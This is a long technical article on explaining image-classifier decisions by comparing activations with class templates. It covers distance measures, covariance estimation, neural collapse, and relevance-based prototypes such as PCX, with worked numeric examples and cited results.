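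The alternatives that did best in the nine models either add up absolute differences or compare only the order of the activations, so a huge value counts merely as the largest. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes recos, which gives a perfect score whenever two vectors rank their entries in the same order, and reports that it consistently beat cosine on 11 embedding models. Parupudi didn't test recos, but the comparison suggests that order-based measures help little when the variance is well spread.

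They also discard a lot of information that is useful for explaining a decision. The toy photograph (8, 5), the zebra mean (8, 6) and the horse mean (8, 1) all have more mane than stripe activation, so recos would give both templates a perfect score. An exact tie is unlikely with hundreds of units, but differences in strength still have no effect unless they change the order.

The best template may also depend on the measure. Soatto (2008), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, notes that the mean is the best template for squared Euclidean distance and the median is best for absolute differences. If a unit's activations in five samples are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, the mean is 3 and the median is 1. The absolute differences add up to 16 from the mean and 10 from the median, while the squared differences add up to 80 from the mean and 100 from the median.

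### When the scale is an accident of training

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a learned user vector and a learned item vector. Multiplying the first entry of every item vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged. But it raises the cosine between the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.98.

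One common training objective does not fix this scale, so the cosines are arbitrary. One extreme choice of scale makes the similarity between any two different items 0. Another objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, does fix the scale, but it is not known whether it produces the best similarities. Steck and colleagues proved their results only for linear models, but they expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

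In a ReLU network, too, dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every logit unchanged. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 3 and 0.2, rescaling the first unit this way changes the Euclidean distances to A and B from 3 and 1 to 0.3 and 1. The nearest template is now A instead of B, although the network computes the same function. The Mahalanobis distances are still 1 and 5, because the unit's standard deviation shrinks along with its activations.

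Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to how the vectors were trained. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the optimiser can't rescale units freely, and cosine becomes meaningful. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales of the units have already changed the vectors' directions. Bouhsine lists deep networks with batch normalisation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) among the cases where the problem does arise, and many ordinary image classifiers use both. Someone explaining an existing classifier can't change how it was trained, so the practical option is to standardise the units or use Mahalanobis distance.

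A more basic objection to cosine is that it discards vector length, which *Magnitude Matters* (2025) argues can carry meaning. However, Parupudi tested two length-sensitive measures from an earlier paper by the same author and found that their advantage remained when every vector had length 1, so length couldn't explain it.

The same cosine may also indicate different degrees of match for different templates. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines from BERT understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. If class frequency has a similar effect, a fixed threshold such as 0.8 would not be equally strict for common and rare classes. It is safer to compare a sample's cosine with the typical values for that class's own members.

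### Estimating the covariance

Mahalanobis distance requires a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get from few samples. Suppose the only two horses available have activations (7, 0.9) and (9, 1.1). Both units vary, but two points always lie on a line, so the estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, and a new horse even slightly off the line would count as infinitely far away. In general, n samples vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. With 50 photographs and 512 units, at least 463 independent directions have an estimated variance of zero.

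Variance estimates can still be far off when there are more samples than units. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, 1,024 samples of 512 independent, normally distributed units give estimates between about 0.09 and 2.9, depending on the direction. Because Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, it gives the most weight to directions whose variance is underestimated by chance.

Goswami and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes, froze it, and added another 50 in five steps by storing only their means and covariances. The table shows the final accuracy over all 100 classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and the ImageNet subset has 1,300.

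| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 14.6% | 33.5% |
| Same, with shrinkage | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Same, with shrinkage and every variance rescaled to 1 | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Same, after also taking square roots of the activations | 62.1% | 70.9% |

Taking square roots makes lopsided distributions more like bell curves. It also raised the scores for Euclidean distance to 54.4% and 66.2%. Most of the benefit of Mahalanobis distance came from the added classes. Euclidean distance already worked very well on the classes the network had been trained to recognise, so it is a reasonable first choice for explaining an ordinary classifier's decisions.

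Shrinkage pulls an unreliable covariance towards a simpler one. In its basic form, it adds a multiple of the average variance to every unit's variance. The variances estimated from the two horses are 2 and 0.02, which average 1.01. Adding 1.01 to both makes the matrix invertible, and the distance from the mean to a horse at (8, 1.2) drops from infinity to about 0.2. Goswami and colleagues also add a multiple of the average covariance between units. With only five images per class, they added 100 times the averages, so the variances and covariances estimated from those images have little effect on the result.

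Another remedy is to estimate one covariance for all classes by pooling each sample's deviation from its own class mean. A hundred classes with 50 samples each then provide 5,000 deviations. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this as the basis of a standard detector of unfamiliar inputs. A shared covariance assumes that all classes spread around their means in the same way. In Goswami and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy averaged over all the steps was 64.8% with Euclidean distance, 68.8% with a shared covariance and 70.9% with one per class. *Multi-Domain Few-Shot Learning and Dataset for Agricultural Applications* (2021) combines the shared and per-class covariances, with a weight that depends on how many samples the class has.

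Estimating fewer numbers also helps. Keeping only the variances requires 512 numbers instead of 131,328, but ignores correlations. In *Time Series Classification by Class-Specific Mahalanobis Distance Measures* (2010), a separate distance for each class gave competitive results with either this simplification or shrinkage. Another option is to first reduce the activations to the 50 directions with the most variance, whose covariance has 1,275 separate numbers. But these may not be the directions that separate the classes, and the comparison ignores any difference outside them.

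## Whether the nearest template gives the network's own decision

The network chooses the class with the highest logit and doesn't use any of these distances. The nearest template can therefore belong to a different class, and the match then doesn't explain the network's decision.

### A head that cancels noise

Suppose the last layer has two units. Unit 1 carries a signal plus noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. The signal is +1 for every sample of class A and −1 for every sample of class B. The noise averages zero, so the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

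With two classes, the decision depends only on the difference between the two logits, so one weight vector can describe the head. The best weight vector is (1, −1), and the head answers A when the score is positive. This subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which removes the noise completely, so the head is always right.

A sample of class A with a noise value of −3 has activations h = (−2, −3). The squared distance from h is 18 to A's mean and 10 to B's mean, so the nearest-class-mean rule picks B. The head's score is −2 + 3 = +1, so the network correctly predicts A.

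The rule goes wrong because it ignores unit 2. The squared distance to B minus the squared distance to A is 4h₁, so the rule picks A whenever unit 1 is positive, whatever the value of unit 2. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the rule mislabels about 37% of samples. An explanation based on the two means would also omit unit 2, because both means are zero in that unit. But setting unit 2 to zero in this sample would change the head's score from +1 to −2 and the prediction from A to B.

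Mahalanobis distance fixes the problem in this example. Suppose each unit also has a little noise of its own, with variance 0.01, so the covariance matrix can be inverted. The sample's Mahalanobis distance is then 1.0 from A's mean and 14.2 from B's. The sample differs from A's mean by (−3, −3), which is ordinary because the shared noise moves both units together, but it differs from B's mean by (−1, −3), which the shared noise can't produce. Mahalanobis distance works here because the head is the best linear classifier for the data. A real network's head may not be, and the covariance of a real layer is harder to estimate.

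### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train linear classifiers on brain recordings to find out which channels carry information about, say, an imagined hand movement. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the noise-cancelling example to show that the classifier's weights can't be used to identify these channels. If the noise is the heartbeat, for instance, the second channel contains only heartbeat but gets a weight as large as the first channel's.

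They distinguish two kinds of vector. An activation pattern a describes how strongly a signal s appears in each channel, and belongs to a forward model of how the data arise:

x = a·s + noise

An extraction filter w belongs to a backward model, which recovers an estimate of the signal from the data:

ŝ = w·x

In the example above, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −1). Class means describe patterns, and here half the difference between the means of A and B is (1, 0). The head's weights are a filter.

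The nearest-class-mean rule and the best linear classifier can differ even when the noise isn't identical in both channels. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although it has no class information. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted combination. For these distributions, the nearest-class-mean rule would mislabel about 7% of samples and the best linear classifier about 1%.

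A filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single signal with variance σ², the formula that *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies to magnetic recordings of brain activity becomes

a = Σw / σ²

where Σ is the covariance of the data over all samples. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output. In the noise-cancelling example with a noise variance of 9, unit 1 has a variance of 10, unit 2 has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. The weights (1, −1) give (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0), and σ² is 1, so the result is exactly the pattern.

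The appropriate vector depends on the question. Haufe and colleagues were thinking of a surgeon who must know which tissue serves a function before cutting. The surgeon needs the pattern, and relying on the filter would be dangerous. Someone explaining a classifier's decision wants to know what the classifier used. This classifier used unit 2 to correct for noise in unit 1, and converting the head's weights into a pattern would hide that. However, the weights alone could mislead a reader into thinking that unit 2 carries evidence for class B. A good explanation needs both the pattern and the weights to show that unit 1 contains the signal and unit 2 corrects for its noise.

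Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same division inside image networks. They looked for the direction in activation space that represents a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The usual method fits a linear classifier to activations with and without the concept and uses its weights, a filter, as the direction. They proposed using a pattern instead, which for two groups is the difference between the group means. They obtained the true direction by comparing activations for pairs of images that differed only in the concept.

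The researchers tested both methods at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on skin photographs with added timestamps, hand X-rays with altered brightness, and synthetic birds. The pattern was closer to the true direction at every layer on all three datasets, while the filter separated the two groups better. Rescaling the units brought the filter closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer. The researchers fitted these classifiers for the test and did not use the networks' own heads. But training also pushes a head to separate classes, so its weights can differ from the class means for the same reason.

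### When the two rules coincide

The nearest-class-mean rule is itself linear, with weights μ and bias −‖μ‖²/2. The head picks the same class for every possible activation vector if its weights and biases have the form

w_c = αμ_c + v and b_c = −α‖μ_c‖²/2 + k

where α is a positive number. The vector v and the constant k must be the same for all classes, so they add the same amount to every logit and don't affect which is highest.

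The horse and zebra network from the earlier sections meets this condition. Its zebra weights minus its horse weights are (0, 2), which is parallel to the zebra mean minus the horse mean, (0, 5). Both rules switch from horse to zebra at a stripe activation of 3.5. In the noise-cancelling example, the head's weights point along (1, −1), but the difference between the means points along (1, 0). These directions are not parallel, so the rules must disagree for some activations.

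Long training tends to bring a network close to this condition. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described four changes in the last layer that continue after the network classifies almost all its training samples correctly. In the table, μ_G is the average activation over all classes, C is the number of classes, and Σ_W is the covariance within classes. W stacks the head's weight vectors, M stacks the centred means μ_c − μ_G, and the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

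| Property | Change during training | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Samples gather at their class mean | Σ_W → 0 |
| NC2 | Centred means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ becomes equal for all classes; the cosine between any two centred means → −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3 | Head weights line up with centred means | W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 |
| NC4 | The head picks the class with the nearest mean | class with the highest w_c·h + b_c → class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖ |

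With three classes, the cosine in NC2 is −0.5, so the centred means point 120 degrees apart. With ten classes it is −0.11, and with a thousand it is close to 0.

Expanding the squared distance around μ_G shows how NC2 and NC3 lead to NC4:

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest dot product in the middle term. By NC3, the head's weights are proportional to μ_c − μ_G, so with suitable biases the head ranks the classes by that same dot product. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 when the head is the best one for the given activations. Their proof covers squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which penalises a low probability for the correct class.

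The noise-cancelling network violates NC1 because noise spreads each class along a diagonal. An earlier layer could do the subtraction and pass on only the signal. All A samples would then share one activation and all B samples another, so the head would have no noise left to cancel.

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They tried 10 learning rates for each family on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other six datasets, 480 models in total. For each pairing of dataset and family, they kept the learning rate with the best final test result. They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet and 350 on the others. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of images. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of images.

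All four properties strengthened during training. In particular, the share of test images on which the head and the nearest training mean disagreed fell towards zero. But the final ImageNet networks classified only 50% to 64% of test images correctly, so the two rules must often have picked the same wrong class.

### Agreement at earlier layers

NC4 concerns the last layer. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) measured agreement at earlier layers by computing the class means at each layer and counting how often the class with the nearest mean differed from the network's final prediction.

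Ben-Shaul and Dekel used ResNets on five image datasets and the language model BERT on four two-class text tasks. The mismatch was generally lower in deeper layers, on both training and test data. It also tended to keep falling after the network had stopped making errors on the training set. They state both patterns as conjectures supported by their plots, so the patterns aren't guaranteed for a new network.

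They also propose a remedy, but only for networks whose training can still be changed. It adds a penalty to the training objective for the squared distance between each sample's activations and the mean for its class, from a chosen layer onwards. This lowered the mismatch in almost all layers. Test accuracy at the end of training rose from 54.1% to 56.7% on STL10 and from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST.

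The agreement appears earlier in the network for easier tasks. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, counted the training images for which the nearest class mean and the network gave different labels. The count reached zero well before the end of the network for MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The variation within CIFAR-100 classes also showed no clear decrease over training, so nearest means can reproduce the network's labels on training data even when the classes haven't collapsed to points.

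*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest class mean gives the correct label for nearly all training samples. In the paper's convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 with eight or more hidden layers, the nearest-class-mean rule was about 100% accurate on training data from the eighth layer onwards. Adding layers hardly changed the effective depth, so deeper networks only had more layers at the end where the classes were already separate.

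Wrong training labels can increase the effective depth. For a network with ten convolutional layers trained on MNIST, the effective depth (allowing 1% errors) was 5 with correct labels and 10 with 2% of the labels replaced by random ones. In networks trained on corrupted labels, the nearest means at intermediate layers also tended to classify test images more accurately than the network itself. A mismatch at an intermediate layer may therefore come from later layers fitting bad labels. In that case, the template's class is more likely than the network's prediction to be correct, though it is a worse explanation of that prediction.

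### New images, rare classes and incomplete training

Agreement on training data is weak evidence of agreement on new images. A network that has memorised its training set can place every training sample near the right class mean without doing the same for images it hasn't seen. In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) defines NC4 for new test samples and treats the count on training samples as a sanity check. Parker and colleagues leave it to later work to establish whether their layer-by-layer results hold on new data. The test results from Papyan and colleagues and from Ben-Shaul and Dekel are better evidence, although their test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

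Imbalanced classes create a different kind of disagreement, because a class mean doesn't reflect how common the class is. Suppose a layer has one unit, with mean +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The nearest-class-mean rule switches between classes at 0. If A is nine times as common as B, the head that makes the fewest errors switches at −1.10, since a sample midway between the means probably belongs to A. The rules disagree on every sample between −1.10 and 0, which includes about 14% of A and 38% of B. Explaining this head's decisions with class means would therefore give the wrong decision more often for samples from the rare class.

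The known correction is to include class frequency in the comparison. If all units vary independently with variance σ², this means subtracting 2σ² times the natural logarithm of each class's frequency from the squared distance to its template. In this example, that moves the switching point to −1.10. The correction shrinks as the variance shrinks, so it hardly matters in a fully collapsed network. Papyan and colleagues balanced all their datasets and didn't test this. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) cites later studies that also observed a highly structured last layer with imbalanced data, but a regular structure doesn't by itself make the two rules agree.

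Training of many practical networks also stops before the last layer collapses. Sciandra and colleagues studied what happens before that point by tracking the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at every layer in three kinds of image network. Compared with its value after the first epoch, the ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones. This division appeared early in training and then remained stable. They used this division to remove the later layers during training, attached a new head, and reached accuracy comparable to that of the full network.

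So part of the collapse starts long before training error reaches zero. But Sciandra and colleagues say they don't assume full collapse, and the ratio doesn't measure how often the two rules agree. The ratio is 18 in the noise-cancelling example, where the rules often disagree. Adding a third unit with high variance, the same mean for both classes and a head weight of zero would raise the ratio further without changing either rule's answers.

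Good accuracy doesn't guarantee collapse either. Sciandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, which found that a network can generalise to new data without collapse. The safest check is to count how often the nearest template's class differs from the network's prediction on held-out samples, separately for each class and at the layer that supplies the templates. For a single decision, it is enough to compare the two, and the explanation should report any difference.

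### Head weights against centroids in a ResNet34

Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine between each class's activations and its templates in their ResNet34. It was about 0.5 for head weights and 0.79 to 0.93 for class means (centroids). These results seem at first to contradict neural collapse, as does their two-dimensional map of 20 sparrow species. On the map, the k-means prototypes lie inside the clusters, but the head weights rarely fall near their species, even after rescaling to the length of the class's activations.

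Despite this, replacing the head with k-means prototypes hardly changed accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs, with five prototypes per class.

| Images | Network's head, training | Prototypes, training | Network's head, test | Prototypes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| STL10 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| CUB-200 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 78.6% |

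Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two classifiers agree on each image. On CUB-200, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.5% of test images, if the prototypes make all the head's errors and a few more, to 42.3%, if their errors never fall on the same image. They must agree on the training images of MNIST and CUB-200, because both classifiers are always right there.

The low cosines don't directly conflict with neural collapse, because NC3 concerns centred means and Boubekki and Clemmensen don't mention centring. In the horse and zebra network, centring the means by subtracting the average over both classes, (8, 3.5), turns the zebra mean into (0, 2.5) and the horse mean into (0, −2.5). These are parallel to the head's weights, so both cosines rise to 1, from 0.6 for zebra and −0.12 for horse.

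The published averages allow a rough estimate of this effect in the ResNet34. The estimate assumes that all centred class means are equally long, that the shared average is at right angles to them, and that samples scatter randomly around their means. Even head weights perfectly aligned with the centred means would then have a cosine with uncentred activations of only about 0.67 on MNIST, 0.51 on STL10 and 0.65 on CUB-200. The reported values are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.51. The lack of centring would therefore account for most of the gap between head weights and centroids on STL10 and CUB-200 and about half of it on MNIST. The rest may be real misalignment, which could be checked by measuring the centred cosines.

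The training stage differs too. The ResNet34 reached 95.6% training accuracy on STL10, while Papyan and colleagues put the start of the terminal phase on that dataset at 99.9%, so one would not expect full collapse in this network.

The same table shows that an uncentred cosine can reveal little about a template. Boubekki and Clemmensen also trained ProtoPNet, the network that decides by comparing image regions with prototypes. On CUB-200, its prototypes had an average cosine of 0.98 with activations of their own class and 0.97 with those of all other classes. Almost all of the similarity was therefore common to every class, and ProtoPNet classified only 66.4% of the test images correctly, even though the first number alone would make its prototypes better templates than the k-means centroids.

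When a replacement head determines the output from the nearest prototype, reporting that prototype faithfully describes the new classifier's last step. It explains the original network's decision only if the original head would have used the same information. For this reason, Boubekki and Clemmensen keep the original head in one part of their method. They use prototypes to divide an image into regions with similar activations, and the head's weights to estimate how much each region matters. A region's importance for a class is h·w/‖w‖², where h is the region's activation vector and w is the class's weight vector. This value is 1 when h equals w. Dividing by ‖w‖² lets them compare values across classes with weight vectors of different lengths.

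### The same label for different reasons

Even when both rules pick the same class, they may depend on different things. In the noise-cancelling example, a sample of class A with a noise value of +3 has activations (4, 3). Its squared distance is 18 to A's mean and 34 to B's, and the head's score is +1, so both rules choose A. The nearest-class-mean rule chooses A because unit 1's activation is high. The head subtracts unit 2's activation from unit 1's to cancel the noise, which leaves only 1 of the 4 points. If unit 2 rose to 5, the head would switch to B, while the nearest mean would still be A.

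Agreement on every label in a dataset can hide this difference, because the dataset may not contain samples that reveal it. If the noise in the example stayed within ±0.9, the two rules would agree on every sample but still respond differently to a change in unit 2. Testing whether they give the same label for the same reason therefore requires changing activations and comparing the effects.

Collapse makes the two rules similar in this respect as well, since the head's weights then follow the differences between the class means. But the resulting explanation is limited. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with up to 75% of the labels replaced at random, and the nearest-class-mean rule still separated the training classes in the last layer before the head. In such a network, a picture of a frog labelled "truck" can lie close to the truck mean. The nearest template and the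 head then both classify it as a truck, and neither shows that the network memorised the picture.

In a fully collapsed layer, every sample's activations equal its class mean. A horse recognised by its shape and one recognised by a photographer's watermark would therefore have the same activations there. Matching them to the nearest template would reproduce the head's calculation exactly, but the difference between the two photographs would appear only in earlier layers.

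## Reading the difference between a sample and its template

Unless a layer has fully collapsed, a sample's activations differ from the mean of its class. For an image of a zebra, listing those differences shows how the network's representation of it departs from that of a typical zebra. The list is easy to misread, however, because the largest difference may have no effect on the prediction.

### One difference per unit

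The simplest breakdown of the mismatch is the vector h − μ, the sample's activations minus the class template. An entry is positive when the unit is more active than usual for the class and negative when it is less active. The squared entries add up to the squared Euclidean distance, so each one measures how much its unit contributes to the mismatch.

Suppose the toy network for horses and zebras has a third unit, which responds to grass. Its mean activation is 4 for both classes, and the head gives it a weight of zero for both. A photograph of a zebra in a meadow produces activations (8, 5, 12).

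| Unit | Photograph | Zebra mean | Difference | Share of squared distance | Effect on zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Grass | 12 | 4 | +8 | 64 | 0 |

The grass unit accounts for 64 of the 65 points of squared distance, so it would come first in any list of differences. The last column gives a different order. Because the head is linear, the photograph's logit minus the average zebra's logit is exactly w·(h − μ), and each unit contributes its weight times its difference. The photograph's logit is 1.5 and the average zebra's is 2.5, and the stripe unit accounts for the whole gap.

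Dividing each difference by the unit's standard deviation, as Mahalanobis distance does for independent units, shows which differences are unusual, but an unusual difference can have no effect on the logit.

The raw differences directly affect the decision when the classifier chooses a class by distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes such a classifier. A network estimates a value for each named concept, and the classifier picks the class whose template of ones and zeros is nearest to those estimates. If a class's template has a one for a concept and the network estimates 0.7, the difference for that concept is 0.3.

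### The contrast with a rival class

Someone who asks why the network chose "zebra" often wants to know why it didn't choose "horse". For the templates, each unit's part in that choice is

(h_i − μ_horse,i)² − (h_i − μ_zebra,i)²

The meadow photograph gets 0 for the mane, 16 − 1 = 15 for the stripes and 64 − 64 = 0 for the grass. The grass contributes nothing because the photograph differs from both means by the same amount. The head's own contrast, the zebra logit minus the horse logit, is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 and also depends only on the stripes.

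The two contrasts diverge when the class means differ in a unit that the head ignores. If horses in the training set usually stood on grass, their mean in the third unit, the grass unit, might be 10. That unit would then contribute 4 − 64 = −60 to the contrast between templates, bringing the total to −45, which would put the photograph nearer to the horse mean. The head's margin would still be 3 in favour of zebra. An explanation based on the templates would point to the grass, which the network doesn't use.

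### From activation to relevance

In the last layer, multiplying each difference by the head's weight for a class shows how much that difference changes the class's logit. In earlier layers, a unit has no single weight for a class, because its activation passes through more layers that can amplify it, cancel it or switch it off. A relevance score estimates such a unit's contribution to a given logit.

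One common method, Input×Gradient, multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. In the last layer the gradient is the weight, so the relevances for the zebra logit are 0, 5 and 0 for the meadow photograph and 0, 6 and 0 for the zebra mean. Subtracting the mean's relevances from the photograph's gives −1 for the stripes and 0 for the grass. These are the exact effects on the logit shown in the table above. At earlier layers the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ − 10) and h₁ is 8, the gradient is zero, although raising h₁ to 15 would change the result.

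Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose two lower units contribute 6 and −2 to a unit, for a total of 4. If that unit has a relevance of 2, the lower units receive 3 and −1. A variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the total before dividing by it, so that a total close to zero doesn't produce enormous scores.

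Relevance always refers to one output. For this photograph, the stripe unit has a relevance of 5 for the zebra logit and −5 for the horse logit, although its activation is the same in both cases.

### Prototypical Concept-based Explanations

Dreyer and colleagues' 2023 method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), works on a trained network and uses relevance vectors instead of activation vectors.

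1. Run the training images of a class through the network and compute every unit's relevance for that class's logit at the chosen layer.
2. Scale each relevance vector so that its absolute values add up to 1.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class. The centres of its clouds are the prototypes.
4. For a new image, compute the relevance vector ν for the predicted class and its likelihood under that class's mixture. A low likelihood marks the prediction as an outlier.
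5. Assign the image to the prototype whose cloud gives it the highest density.
6. Subtract the prototype's centre from ν. Large positive entries are overused concepts, and large negative entries are underused ones.

"Concept" here means whatever a single unit responds to. PCX illustrates each concept with the parts of training images for which the unit was most relevant, and with a heatmap of where the concept matters in the new image. A person then has to decide what the unit stands for, such as "water" or "red".

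The scaling in step 2 turns the scores into percentages, so an increase in one lowers the others. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 2 for water, 4 for red and 4 for feathers, or 20%, 40% and 40%. An image with relevances of 10, 4 and 4 gets 56%, 22% and 22%. The red and feather units now look underused, although they contributed just as much to the logit as they do in the prototype. The unscaled scores are therefore worth checking before concluding that a feature is missing.

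The mixture's covariance can also reveal unusual combinations of activations. In the earlier example of two units with a correlation of 0.9, the sample that differed from the mean by (1, −1) had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20. About 10.5 of this comes from the two units separately, and 9.5 comes from their deviating in opposite directions, which a list of single differences would miss.

### Testing relevance against activation

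Dreyer and colleagues compared prototypes made from relevances with prototypes made from activations, using three networks pretrained on ImageNet. The relevances come from the LRP ε-rule and the activations from average pooling. They report the following scores for 20 classes, averaged over the layers of each network. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | VGG-16, relevance | VGG-16, activation | ResNet-18, relevance | ResNet-18, activation | EfficientNet-B0, relevance | EfficientNet-B0, activation |
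|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 56.4 | 24.8 | 66.5 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 | 55.8 | 78.8 | 60.8 | 82.8 | 60.2 |
| Faithfulness | 12.2 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 | 11.4 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 37.0 | 24.0 |

The assignment test, mentioned earlier, counts how often a new image is assigned to the correct one of eight related animal classes. The eight classes stand in for "sub-strategies" within a single class, such as distant flamingos versus close-ups. Guessing would score 12.5%. In the outlier test, the outliers were images from five other classes of the same animal family, and guessing would score 50.

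Relevance did much better on both tests, but the substitution may exaggerate its advantage for real sub-strategies. Each of the eight classes has its own logit, so relevance vectors can differ even when activations don't. Suppose a lion and a tiger both have activations (3, 3), but the lion's weights are (1, 0) and the tiger's are (0, 1). Their relevance vectors are then (3, 0) and (0, 3). Two kinds of flamingo photograph share one logit, so their relevance vectors wouldn't differ for this reason.

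The faithfulness scores, which measure how far the logit falls after deleting the units most relevant to the nearest prototype, differed far less. Relevance scored 8% to 25% higher, which is more than the standard errors (at most 0.11) but a modest gain for a method designed to pick out the units that the network uses. Activation prototypes were more stable across subsets of the data on two of the three networks, and on all three with maximum pooling. Relevance prototypes are sparser, so fewer units dominate each one and a person has fewer to look at.

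The choice of relevance method also mattered on EfficientNet-B0, where assignment fell from 71.3 with the ε-rule to 50.8 with Input×Gradient. On the other two networks, the methods scored within 0.2 of each other. This fits the mathematics, since the two methods are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks and EfficientNet uses a different activation function.

### Flamingos, cartons and ties

In their main example, Dreyer and colleagues examine a flamingo photograph with a likelihood slightly below the usual range. Its closest prototype represents flamingos standing in water. Compared with that prototype, the model uses the water concept more and the red concept less, which suggests a pale bird with a lot of water around it. The prediction is correct and the differences look harmless.

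Correct predictions can also differ from their prototypes in worrying ways. An ostrich behind a fence counted as an outlier because the fence was highly relevant to the "ostrich" logit, while the prototype had no such relevance. The network also correctly labelled an orange tiger cat asleep on a jaguar-patterned blanket, but the nearest prototype was the one for mislabelled tigers. The concepts for cat eyes and heads were underused, as expected when the cat's eyes are shut.

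A small difference between a sample and its prototype doesn't show that the network relied on relevant features. A new picture with the Chinese watermark from the "carton" class would match that class's prototype well, so the watermark wouldn't appear among the differences. Inspecting the prototypes before using them to judge new predictions addresses this problem. It also helps to look at clusters of training images far from any prototype, such as the cats in cartons, whose cat features raised the "carton" logit. The network gave these images a high probability of being cartons, so checking its confidence would not have revealed the problem.

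The "Windsor tie" case shows the same weakness on an image from outside the training data. A VGG-16 labelled a blurred picture from LSUN, a collection unrelated to ImageNet, as a Windsor tie, and PCX rated it as ordinary. The "blur" concept was highly relevant in both the picture and one of the class's prototypes, because many training images of ties have low resolution. The network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie, and PCX correctly identified blur as a feature the network used. A blurred ambulance, by contrast, counted as an outlier because its nearest prototype showed a sharp one.

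These are selected examples on networks that were already several years old in 2023. A later application, *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026), used PCX with a car detector. In one example, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier, and the most overused concept was one for the side windows of white vehicles. This case shows that PCX can explain a mistake in a newer kind of system. The usefulness of such warnings also depends on the share of mistakes that PCX catches and the share of correct detections that it flags.

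### Contrasting two similar classes

Prototypes for similar classes share most of their features. In VGG-16, the PCX prototypes for the brambling and the robin had a cosine similarity of 0.80. Both depended on orange-brown colouring. A grey-white spotted texture indicated the brambling, while a combination of brown, white and black patches indicated the robin. Someone who saw only the strongest concepts for each bird might not learn why the network predicted one rather than the other.

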